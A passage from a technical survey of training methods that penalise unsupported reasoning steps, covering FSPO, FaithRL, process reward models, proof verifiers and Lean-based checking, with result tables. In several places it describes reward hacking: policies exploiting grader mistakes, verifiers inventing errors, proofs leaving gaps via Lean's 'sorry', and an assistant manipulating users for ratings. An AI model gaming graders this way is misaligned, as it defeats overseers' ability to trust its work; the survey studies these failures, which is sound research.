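| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

Answer-only training reduced support by about four points in the smallest model and by one or two in the largest, but slightly increased it in the middle one. Training on answers alone can therefore make reasoning less well supported, but the effect is modest, inconsistent and much smaller than the gaps between the model pairs. Adding step rewards improved support at every size, though by only about a point at 4B. Some of this gain may come from a shared standard, because Qwen3.5-27B also helped to label the PRM's training data.

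### How well FSPO works

Li and Ng trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. They used step grades only for the questions with passages. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA.

These figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't separate the effect of FSPO from that of ordinary GRPO on the same data. This matters because the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5% even though FSPO graded no steps in the mathematics training.

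An ablation provides a fairer comparison, but it is reported only as training curves for one model on two benchmarks. FSPO did better than both plain GRPO and a version that added the step grades to the reward but never flipped any signs, so the sign rule itself seems to help. Adding passage questions to the training data improved HaluEval-QA accuracy up to 2,000 questions, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results.

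Other teams have since rerun FSPO and GRPO under matched conditions, with less impressive results. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on HaluEval. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave right and wrong answers when they could also decline to answer. Apart from this paper's title, "FaithRL" in this report refers to the unrelated method that penalises the Marlow guess.

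| Rerun | Model | Measure (%) | GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | HaluEval accuracy | 51.1 | 54.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HaluEval accuracy | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | HaluEval accuracy | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Gui and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Right / wrong answers | 80.7 / 16.1 | 73.0 / 11.8 |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right / wrong answers | 82.8 / 14.4 | 66.0 / 18.3 |

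FSPO did slightly better on HaluEval for two of the three models that Hu's team trained, and its average over the team's seven benchmarks was within about a point of GRPO's for each model. In the other rerun, FSPO led one model to give fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones, and the other to give more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Both teams were promoting competing methods and may not have tuned FSPO as carefully as their own. Even so, these results suggest that most of the improvement in FSPO's main table came from reinforcement learning in general.

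### FaithRL penalises every unsupported sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, designed FaithRL for small reasoning models that answer questions about a given passage. It uses two grades for sentences instead of three, so a sentence that the passage does not support gets the same grade as one that the passage contradicts. Before some deductions for repetition, the reward for sentence $j$ is

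$$r_j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \\ +1 & \text{if the answer is right and the passage supports the sentence} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right and the passage does not support it} \end{cases}$$

Every token in the sentence receives this reward. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all reasoning tokens in the group, and FaithRL does not divide by the standard deviation.

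In the Marlow example, the four sentences of the attempt with the right answer get +1, −1, +1 and −1. Every sentence in the other three attempts gets −1. If all the sentences are equally long, the average reward across the group's 14 sentences is −0.71. The table compares the final advantages with FSPO's.

| Sentence | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | +1.41 | +1.71 |
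| "It takes three years to build, so work began in 1928." | +1.41 | −0.29 |
| "Holt was born in 1890." | +1.41 | +1.71 |
| "1928 minus 1890 is 38." | +1.41 | −0.29 |
| "The passage gives no starting date." | +0.47 | −0.29 |

FaithRL penalises the guess and rewards the facts on either side of it, which GRPO and FSPO cannot do here. It may also penalise step 4, even though the subtraction is valid, because the passage never mentions 1928. That penalty is defensible here, but it would be more worrying for a sound inference that combines several facts from the passage. Small entailment checkers often fail to recognise such inferences as supported, and FaithRL would then penalise them as if they were made up.

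The last row shows a more serious problem. The remark about the missing date is accurate, but the attempt does not reach 38, so every sentence in it gets the same penalty as the guess. FSPO handles this attempt better. Nie's team trained on questions whose passages contain the evidence needed to answer them, so a model that reported missing information would usually have been wrong.

### Starting again from the last supported sentence

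A penalty discourages unsupported sentences but doesn't give the policy a better alternative, so FaithRL generates one. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, a program cuts the rollout off just before it, and the policy generates a new ending from that point. The original and the new rollout both go into the group. If the checker finds no unsupported sentence, the policy generates another complete rollout instead, so each question always gets 16 rollouts.

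Nie and colleagues show that this procedure rewards and penalises parts of a solution even without explicit step grades. Let $R$ be the reward of the original rollout and $R'$ the reward of the one with the new ending. The shared beginning appears in both rollouts, so it receives the average of the two rewards. The difference goes to the endings:

$$\text{shared beginning: } \frac{R+R'}{2}, \qquad \text{old ending: } -\frac{R'-R}{2}, \qquad \text{new ending: } +\frac{R'-R}{2}$$

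Suppose a rollout with an unsupported ending gets a reward of 0.2, and the policy then generates a fully supported ending from the same beginning, which gets a reward of 1. The shared beginning gets 0.6, the average of the two, while the old ending gets −0.4 and the new one +0.4. The policy learns to prefer the supported ending after the beginning that previously led to an unsupported one.

The method can backfire if no supported route to the reference answer exists. In the Marlow solution, the program would cut the text after the opening date. The original rollout earns 0.2, averaged over its four sentences and its answer. If the new ending says that the date is missing, its rollout earns −1. The ending with the guess then gets +0.6, and the accurate ending gets −0.6.

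This was probably rare in the published experiments, because the passages contained the answers. In training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from R1's solutions, the new rollout earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 66%. But 61% of the R1-based model's new rollouts still contained an unsupported claim, compared with 88% of the originals.

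Resampling had the biggest effect of any component the team removed. Without it, the percentage of the R1-based model's final answers that the passage supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2% (a relative decrease of 15.77%, according to the paper). The lower figure is barely above the untrained model's 66.2% and well below the 77.3% for answer-only GRPO. Sentence penalties without resampling therefore did little to improve support for final answers, though accuracy was still much higher than with GRPO. The team did not test resampling without sentence penalties, so it is unclear how much the penalties themselves contribute.

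### True sentences that add nothing

If every supported sentence earns a reward, the policy can earn more by repeating the passage. Nie's team saw this when a model was asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The model repeatedly wrote that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*. It gave a date for each man but never compared the dates.

FaithRL discourages redundant sentences with an information-gain penalty. For each new sentence, it uses an embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, to find the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence is supported, FaithRL treats it as redundant. Each time a rollout returns to the same earlier sentence, the deduction grows by 0.2, so the first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated strings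 of words.

Counting only returns to a single earlier sentence makes a difference in long solutions. A simpler version that deducted 0.2 for every similar earlier sentence gave larger penalties in 71% of the long responses that triggered it, and could penalise useful sentences just because several others were on the same subject.

The discount can't lower a sentence's reward below zero, which limits its strength. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, so a sentence with zero reward has a positive advantage if the average is negative. In the Marlow group, training would still encourage such a sentence. Perhaps for this reason, removing the information-gain penalty had only a modest effect, lowering accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1% and the share of supported answers from 79.8% to 77.9%.

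### FaithRL's results

The table shows Nie's main results, averaged over five sets of questions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of final answers that a language-model judge rated as supported by the passage, and the second is the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
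| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL did best among the reinforcement-learning methods on both measures for all three models. However, the gains in support over the untrained models were small for the two Qwen3 models, and these figures measure final answers, not reasoning.

To assess the reasoning itself, the team had Qwen3-32B judge whether each sentence in the models' responses to questions about news articles was supported. For the R1-based model, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% before training to 7.5% after in right-answer solutions, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in wrong-answer solutions. Among the sentences that mattered most to the answer, the share in right-answer solutions fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. The team identified these sentences by removing each one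 and measuring how much less likely the answer became, then tracing back from there.

This is the most direct evidence that a training penalty can remove unsupported steps from solutions with right answers. The evidence again comes from comparing a trained model with an untrained one, but curves from the same experiment suggest that reinforcement learning alone would not have produced the improvement. Under answer-only GRPO, the R1-based model's final answers became better supported while its reasoning became worse.

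The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-1.7B, which started with fewer unsupported sentences. In its right-answer solutions, they fell from 8.3% to 5.4%. A frontier model that writes few unsupported sentences might gain even less, but Nie's team did not train any model larger than Qwen3-1.7B.

Language models also did most of the judging. People annotated 200 responses to test HHEM-2.1, the checker used in training, and found a precision of 86% and recall of 83%. If these figures describe how well it found unsupported sentences, about one penalty in seven fell on a supported sentence. Replacing HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, a much larger general-purpose model, gave worse results for all three policies.

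The researchers also tested whether unsupported steps do harm when the answer is right. They gave GPT-5.2 solutions with right answers but unsupported steps, and had it write new questions about the same articles to trigger the same mistakes. The untrained R1-based model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions, but that figure is inflated because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each solution and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. The comparison between training methods is more informative. On a set of such questions, the passage supported 65.5% of answers after FaithRL and 52.9% after GRPO, a wider gap than on the ordinary questions.

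FaithRL took 32.9 GPU hours to train the R1-based model, compared with 23.5 for GRPO, but it trained the two Qwen3 models faster than GRPO did because they generated far fewer tokens.

### Reducing credit without reversing it

A wrong grade does more damage if it turns a reward into a penalty than if it only shrinks the reward, so Hu's team used a gentler rule. The policy compares each of its steps with the other rollouts in the group and judges whether they support the step (+1), contradict it (−1) or do neither (0). Verdicts based on rollouts with right answers are weighted 0.8, and those based on rollouts with wrong answers 0.2. The weighted total changes the step's advantage by at most 20%.

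The usual change is much smaller than that. A step whose score is one standard deviation below the average for its rollout keeps 95% of a positive advantage, so the Marlow guess's advantage would fall from +1.73 to about +1.64. The method could even favour the guess, because if two rollouts both assumed three years and reached 38, each would count as strong support for the other.

Larger adjustments made training worse, and training collapsed when Hu and colleagues removed the scaling and the limit. FSPO reverses signs completely, yet training with it did not collapse in the reported experiments, so the size of the adjustment is not the only factor. The quality of the grades may be another. When the policy judged that one rollout contradicted another's step, GPT-4.1 agreed only 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the policy model.

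Gui's team took a middle course. If a rollout has a positive advantage, its supported steps get all of it and its unsupported steps get none. If the advantage is negative, the unsupported steps get the full penalty and the supported steps get none. The Marlow guess would get zero credit in a successful rollout, so training would neither reinforce nor penalise it. The researchers also tried leaving unsupported steps with 25%, 50% or 75% of the credit, but removing all of it worked best.

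They changed the reward for answers as well. If a model starts with a proportion $x_0$ of right answers and $y_0$ of wrong ones, a right answer earns $+y_0$, a wrong answer earns $-x_0$, and declining to answer an answerable question earns 0. On one of the test sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong. With those values, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above

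$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0} = \frac{0.592}{0.592+0.163} \approx 78\%$$

The training data also included questions that the model could not answer from the documents provided, with "I don't know" as the correct response. The Marlow question would be one of these. The attempt that reports the missing date would then have an advantage of +1.73, and the three guesses, including the one that answers 38, would each have −0.58.

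During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while answer-only methods produced no meaningful improvement. The method needs to know which documents each question depends on, and many datasets do not record this. The model's final answers improved too, and an ablation shows how much each change contributed:

| Training method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
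|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with step weighting | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both changes | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the new answer reward, which requires no step grades. Adding step weighting to it reduced wrong answers a little further and recovered most of the right answers lost under the new reward.

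## Results in mathematics, from word problems to proofs

FSPO and FaithRL grade sentences against a passage, but most experiments with step feedback have used mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a competent reader can check each line. The early studies tested whether step feedback helped models solve word problems and competition questions. Since 2025, several teams have turned to proofs. A proof often has no final answer to check, and an unjustified claim in it is itself a mistake.

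### Word problems at DeepMind, 2022

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step, among those that reach the right answer. People estimated trace error by checking 200 of these solutions from each version of the model.

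Some versions started from a prompt with five worked examples, and others from fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions. Most then went through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 96 attempts at each problem and the researchers fine-tuned it on a selection of them. Depending on the version, they selected for right answers, a high ORM score or, choosing one step at a time, a high PRM score. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a grader picked one.

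The table gives both error rates as percentages. Where a rate is given as a range, the low end includes only errors that both raters marked, and the high end includes errors that either rater marked.

| Starting point | Rewarded for | Final selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
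| Five examples | Right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM score | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions | ORM score | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM score | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The first two rows show the best-known result. A model that learned only from right answers was almost as accurate as one that imitated human solutions, even though its labels were a few tokens long instead of hundreds. But when its answers were right, they were much more likely to depend on a wrong step.

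Uesato and colleagues summed up the difference by comparing a trace error of 12.4%, the best they reported for reinforcement learning on answers alone, with 3.8% for their best step-based method. However, the model in the 3.7% row was also rewarded only for right answers, after first being trained on human solutions. The 12.4% figure describes models given just five written solutions, so it does not show that rewarding answers always produces bad reasoning. The differences among the last three rows are too small to matter, since 3.4% and 3.8% of 200 solutions differ by less than one solution.

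Most of these figures combine the effect of training with the effect of choosing among 96 solutions. The researchers also measured final-answer error when the model wrote a single solution, always taking the most likely next token. The model fine-tuned on human solutions had an error of 41.1%. Rewarding right answers reduced this to 35.0%, training with the PRM to 34.4% and training with the ORM to 31.2%. Training with the PRM was only slightly better than rewarding right answers, possibly because the PRM had been trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions.

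Sound reasoning also had a practical benefit. When the system could decline the 30% of problems on which its grader was least confident, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold for the model that started from five examples and was trained on answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a grader can use the steps to judge how far to trust an answer, but only if correct answers usually come with correct steps.

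### Why a grader trained on answers learned to check steps

The ORM's behaviour surprised the researchers. They had trained it to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, but its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and answer-based labels only 77% of the time.

Part of the gap is expected. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 5. The answer-based labels mark all six steps as incorrect, while the step labels mark the first four as correct. An ORM given only step 1 has no information about the later error, so it will reasonably predict success. This prediction matches the step label but not the answer-based label, which is the kind the ORM was trained on.

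Uesato and colleagues proposed another reason, that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. Their best evidence is that using the ORM to choose among solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error counts only solutions with right answers, so a grader that ignored the steps could not have produced this reduction.

They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

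### Competition problems at OpenAI, 2023

Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for step labels, using a stronger base model (GPT-4), far more human feedback, and the harder MATH dataset. Their model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. The PRM's top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. An ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

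This was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's was full of convincing wrong ones. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from one small model, then labelled the same solutions in three ways:

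- The large PRM labelled each step, up to the first error.
- The large PRM gave one label to the whole solution.
- A program checked the final answer.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a separate grader on each of three sets of labels and tested how often each grader picked a right answer from 500 attempts. Step labels produced the best grader at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from a process reward model came second, and answer checks came last.

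The design separates two advantages of step labels. With the large PRM as judge, step labels and whole-solution labels give the same information about a sound solution, namely that every step is correct. For a flawed solution, step labels also locate the first error, so the gap between graders trained on these two kinds of label measures the value of knowing that location. The gap between graders trained on whole-solution labels and those trained on answer checks mostly reflects the harm from right answers reached through bad reasoning.

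Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought whole-solution labels were the more relevant baseline, because MATH arguably overstates how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer. DeepMind's researchers considered such cases unlikely in mathematics. The later finding that half of a small model's solutions with right answers contained a wrong step suggests that OpenAI's team was closer to the truth, at least for weaker models on harder problems.

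The comparison is limited because a larger model supplied the step labels, which may be easier for small graders to learn than labels from people. The test also scored solutions only by whether the final answer was right. OpenAI trained no policy against these graders, so the results show better selection of solutions but don't show that a model's reasoning improved.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

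When DeepSeek trained its R1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it chose to reward answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are difficult to scale up.
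- A policy trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit its mistakes (reward hacking). Retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the process.

They acknowledged that PRMs rank finished solutions well and can help guide a search. In their experiments, however, the benefits for large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computing. They gave no figures for this comparison, and said their failures did not show that the approach could never work.

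The first reason still applies to models that try out ideas and abandon them. The second is weaker than it was, because language-model judges have improved a great deal. The third is an empirical claim, and recent experiments suggest that "inevitably" is too strong.

### Reinforcement learning with an unsupervised PRM

In 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, each with a different reward. The first reward was a program's check of the final answer. The second came from their unsupervised PRM, which learns from a language model's own probabilities, and the third came from a PRM trained on human step labels. They followed the method in *Stop Summation* (2025), which scores a solution by roughly its lowest step reward instead of the sum, so that extra easy steps cannot make up for a bad one.

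The table gives each policy's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. An asterisk means reward hacking disrupted at least one run, so the researchers used the last version of the model from before the hacking began.

| Policy | Answer check | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | No usable result | 54.3% |
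| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | No usable result | 48.6%* |

The unsupervised PRM beat the answer check by about four points for the smallest policy, two for the next and one for the last. The one-point gain could easily be noise, since scores on a single problem set often varied by about a point between runs. Still, the unsupervised PRM needed no reference answers, so it would have been useful even if it had only matched the answer check.

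With the PRM trained on human labels, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. This supports DeepSeek's concern, but both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of reward hacking.

These results do not show that step rewards would help a frontier model, which is far larger and trains for much longer. They also measure whether answers were right, so they are not direct evidence that the policies made fewer unsupported claims.

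### How often right answers rest on poor reasoning

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark to estimate how often larger models reach right answers through seriously flawed reasoning. They gave 150 problems to 14 models, including members of the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. The problems emphasise handling several constraints at once or constructing an example more than routine calculation. Of the 2,100 solutions, 996 had the right answer. Of these, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning, and the researchers described them as lucky guesses.

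What counts as a lucky guess depends on the scoring formula:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\text{valid steps}}{\text{all steps}} - \text{length penalty} - \text{first-error penalty}$$

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each step was valid by comparing it with a short human-written outline of the necessary reasoning. The length penalty subtracted up to 3 points if a solution had many more or fewer steps than the outline. The first-error penalty subtracted up to 5 points and was largest when the error came early.

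Suppose the outline has five steps and a five-step solution is wrong only at step 1. The solution starts with 8 points, loses 5 for the early error and ends with 3, so it counts as a lucky guess. A ten-step solution with the same single error starts with 9, loses the same 5 and another 3 for its length, and ends with 1. If the error came at the last step instead, the deduction would be smaller and the solution could score well above 3.

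The 6.6% figure therefore leaves out many solutions with minor or late errors. Xie and colleagues counted any wrong step, so their figure of 50% for Qwen3-8B is not comparable. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.64 with those of human annotators, so some of the 66 were probably misjudged. Badly flawed reasoning behind a right answer seems to have been uncommon, but far from negligible, in the larger models of 2025.

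### Training a verifier for proofs

Rewarding final answers does not work for proofs, because every attempt to prove a given statement ends with the same conclusion, and only the argument distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models rewarded for final answers often wrote invalid proofs and also approved proofs with obvious flaws.

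They solved this by training a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe gap scores 0. Under the verifier's instructions, a proof that relies on a theorem from a paper cannot score 1 unless it also proves that theorem, so even a true claim counts as a fault if the proof doesn't justify it.

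Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score $s'$ came to the expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier could earn this reward in full even if its criticism was unsupported. If an expert gave a proof 0 because its third step was unjustified, the verifier could also give it 0 but report a nonexistent error in the first step.

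To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second grading model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a problem now lowered the reward even if the score was right. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Part of this rise may come from the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

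### Rewarding a model for admitting a gap

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. Each response contains a proof and the model's own assessment of it. If the response follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward in several cases, assuming that accurate self-assessments get the top rating of 1.

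| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot complete a proof receives a higher reward for identifying the gap than for hiding it, an incentive that answer-only training lacks. A finished proof still receives a much higher reward than one with an acknowledged gap, so the model also has an incentive to repair the gap.

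As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The team began running the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. The automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It used a large amount of computing at test time, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, running 64 analyses of each proof, and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. However, the results reflect both training and a very extensive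 search.

### One grade for a whole proof

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then applied reinforcement learning with a marking scheme for each problem.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes, which award up to seven points. In one example, a proof earns four points for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it eventually repeats. That scheme also lists claims that earn nothing without justification. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the schemes. It was instructed to give credit for intermediate claims only if the proof justified them, though a plausible claim with too little justification could earn some of the points.

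Each proof receives a single grade, so under GRPO an unjustified claim also lowers the reward for the sound steps in the same proof. This is formally outcome supervision, but the outcome being graded is now the quality of the argument.

The table shows percentage scores on two sets of proof problems and one set of problems with checkable answers. In the "extended search" row, the model can write many proofs and combine them, using about 20 times as many tokens.

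| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with extended search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685B) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Before the extended search, nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitating good proofs. Reinforcement learning added almost 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench, although the researchers never trained the model on problems that asked only for an answer. Learning to justify its claims seems to have helped the model find right answers too.

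Qu and colleagues tested the training grader on 438 solutions that people had already graded, measuring how far each solution stood above or below the average for its problem. Even with the best instructions, which told it to follow the marking scheme strictly, the grader was off from the human grades by about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. With more flexible instructions, which treated the scheme as advice, it was off by about 1.4 points.

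Gemini 3 Pro assigned the scores in the table, and a policy could in theory have learned to write proofs that appeal to language models. An experienced human evaluator therefore read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator found no clear evidence of reward hacking and agreed with the automatic grades on most problems, though they were sometimes a little generous. In the one serious disagreement, the evaluator rejected a long calculation because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

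Demanding rigour can also reduce the number of right answers. Qu and colleagues tried a search procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2 that rejects any solution with incomplete reasoning. It lowered QED-Nano's score on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. Good solutions to such problems often skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions, and the procedure sometimes replaced them with solutions that looked more rigorous but had wrong answers. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so its effect depends on the model.

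### Checking a proof several times

A subtle gap in a proof is easy to miss on one reading, so the system described in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a verifier read each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if the verifier approves it every time. The researchers trained the verifier with a reward for matching an expert's analysis of the proof, not just the expert's verdict. The full system reached an F1 score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score.

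If each reading has an independent 30% chance of detecting a certain gap, eight readings will detect it 94% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a sound proof, the system will reject 34% of sound proofs. This may be acceptable when choosing a proof to submit, since the model can write another, but in training it would penalise a lot of good work. Readings by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so all eight may miss a gap that the model tends to overlook.

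Recent results suggest that models can now write complete natural-language proofs for very hard problems. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used open models to build a system that writes, checks and revises proofs without a formal prover or any other tool. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied a stricter standard to the same six problems. A complete proof earned seven points, and a proof that left any essential step unproved earned zero. Each proof was audited by a frontier model that had not written it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of the 18 runs that used coding agents or the AutoFyn system. The report evaluated finished proofs rather than a training method, but its results show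 that a model can meet a standard under which one unsupported claim reduces the score to zero.

### Formal proofs

With a proof assistant such as Lean, nobody has to judge whether a step follows. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference. Lean rejects even a true claim if the proof does not support it.

The Marlow solution would fail this test. Given only that the bridge opened in 1931 and that Holt was born in 1890, Lean can confirm that the difference is 41 years, but it cannot derive that work began in 1928. An author could add the assumption that construction took three years, and Lean would then accept 38, but the assumption would be stated as a condition of the theorem.

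*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks as step rewards. A Lean proof often consists of commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or apply a known lemma. Earlier training methods mostly used Lean to accept or reject whole proofs, but this method also uses Lean's response to each tactic. If the third of five tactics fails, the policy receives feedback on where the proof failed, and the failure also invalidates the later tactics. The method therefore gets first-error labels without human labellers or a fallible PRM.

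When a tactic fails, the step may still be true, and another tactic might prove it. The failure shows only a lack of proof, which is the right thing to measure when penalising unsupported steps, although the penalty can also fall on a good idea that the policy expressed badly.

### What formal checking leaves unchecked

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone must first translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can contain errors that are easy to miss. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If an author stored the Marlow dates as natural numbers and wrote Holt's age as the opening year minus her birth year, the formula would give an age of 0 for an architect born after the bridge opened. Lean would accept proofs about this formula without warning that it does not always mean "age".

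A translation can also add a condition that was not in the original problem, which would bring back the three-year guess as a premise. The proof would be valid, but for an easier problem. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. A training system that checked only whether the code compiled would reward a policy for leaving out the difficult steps.

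Most people and models write their mathematics in ordinary language, and a formal proof does not by itself show that the prose beside it is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) therefore trains a verifier for natural-language proofs on labels based on Lean. A proof counts as correct only if its Lean version compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones.

The verifier labels every step, and its step score is

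$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that it marks correct and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6, then $R_c$ is 1, $R_i$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. Multiplying the two shares prevents an easy shortcut, because a verifier that approves or rejects every step of such a proof scores zero.

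The labels are still only as reliable as the comparison between the prose and the Lean code. If the written proof skips a justification that the formal version includes, the code will compile, and only the reviewing model can detect the omission.

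## Results outside mathematics

Researchers have tried two ways of penalising unsupported reasoning steps outside mathematics, and the results are much more mixed than those in mathematics. A developer working on legal or medical reasoning could start with a grader trained on mathematics, since several are free to download. If that grader fails, one built for the new field might still work.

### How far mathematical graders transfer

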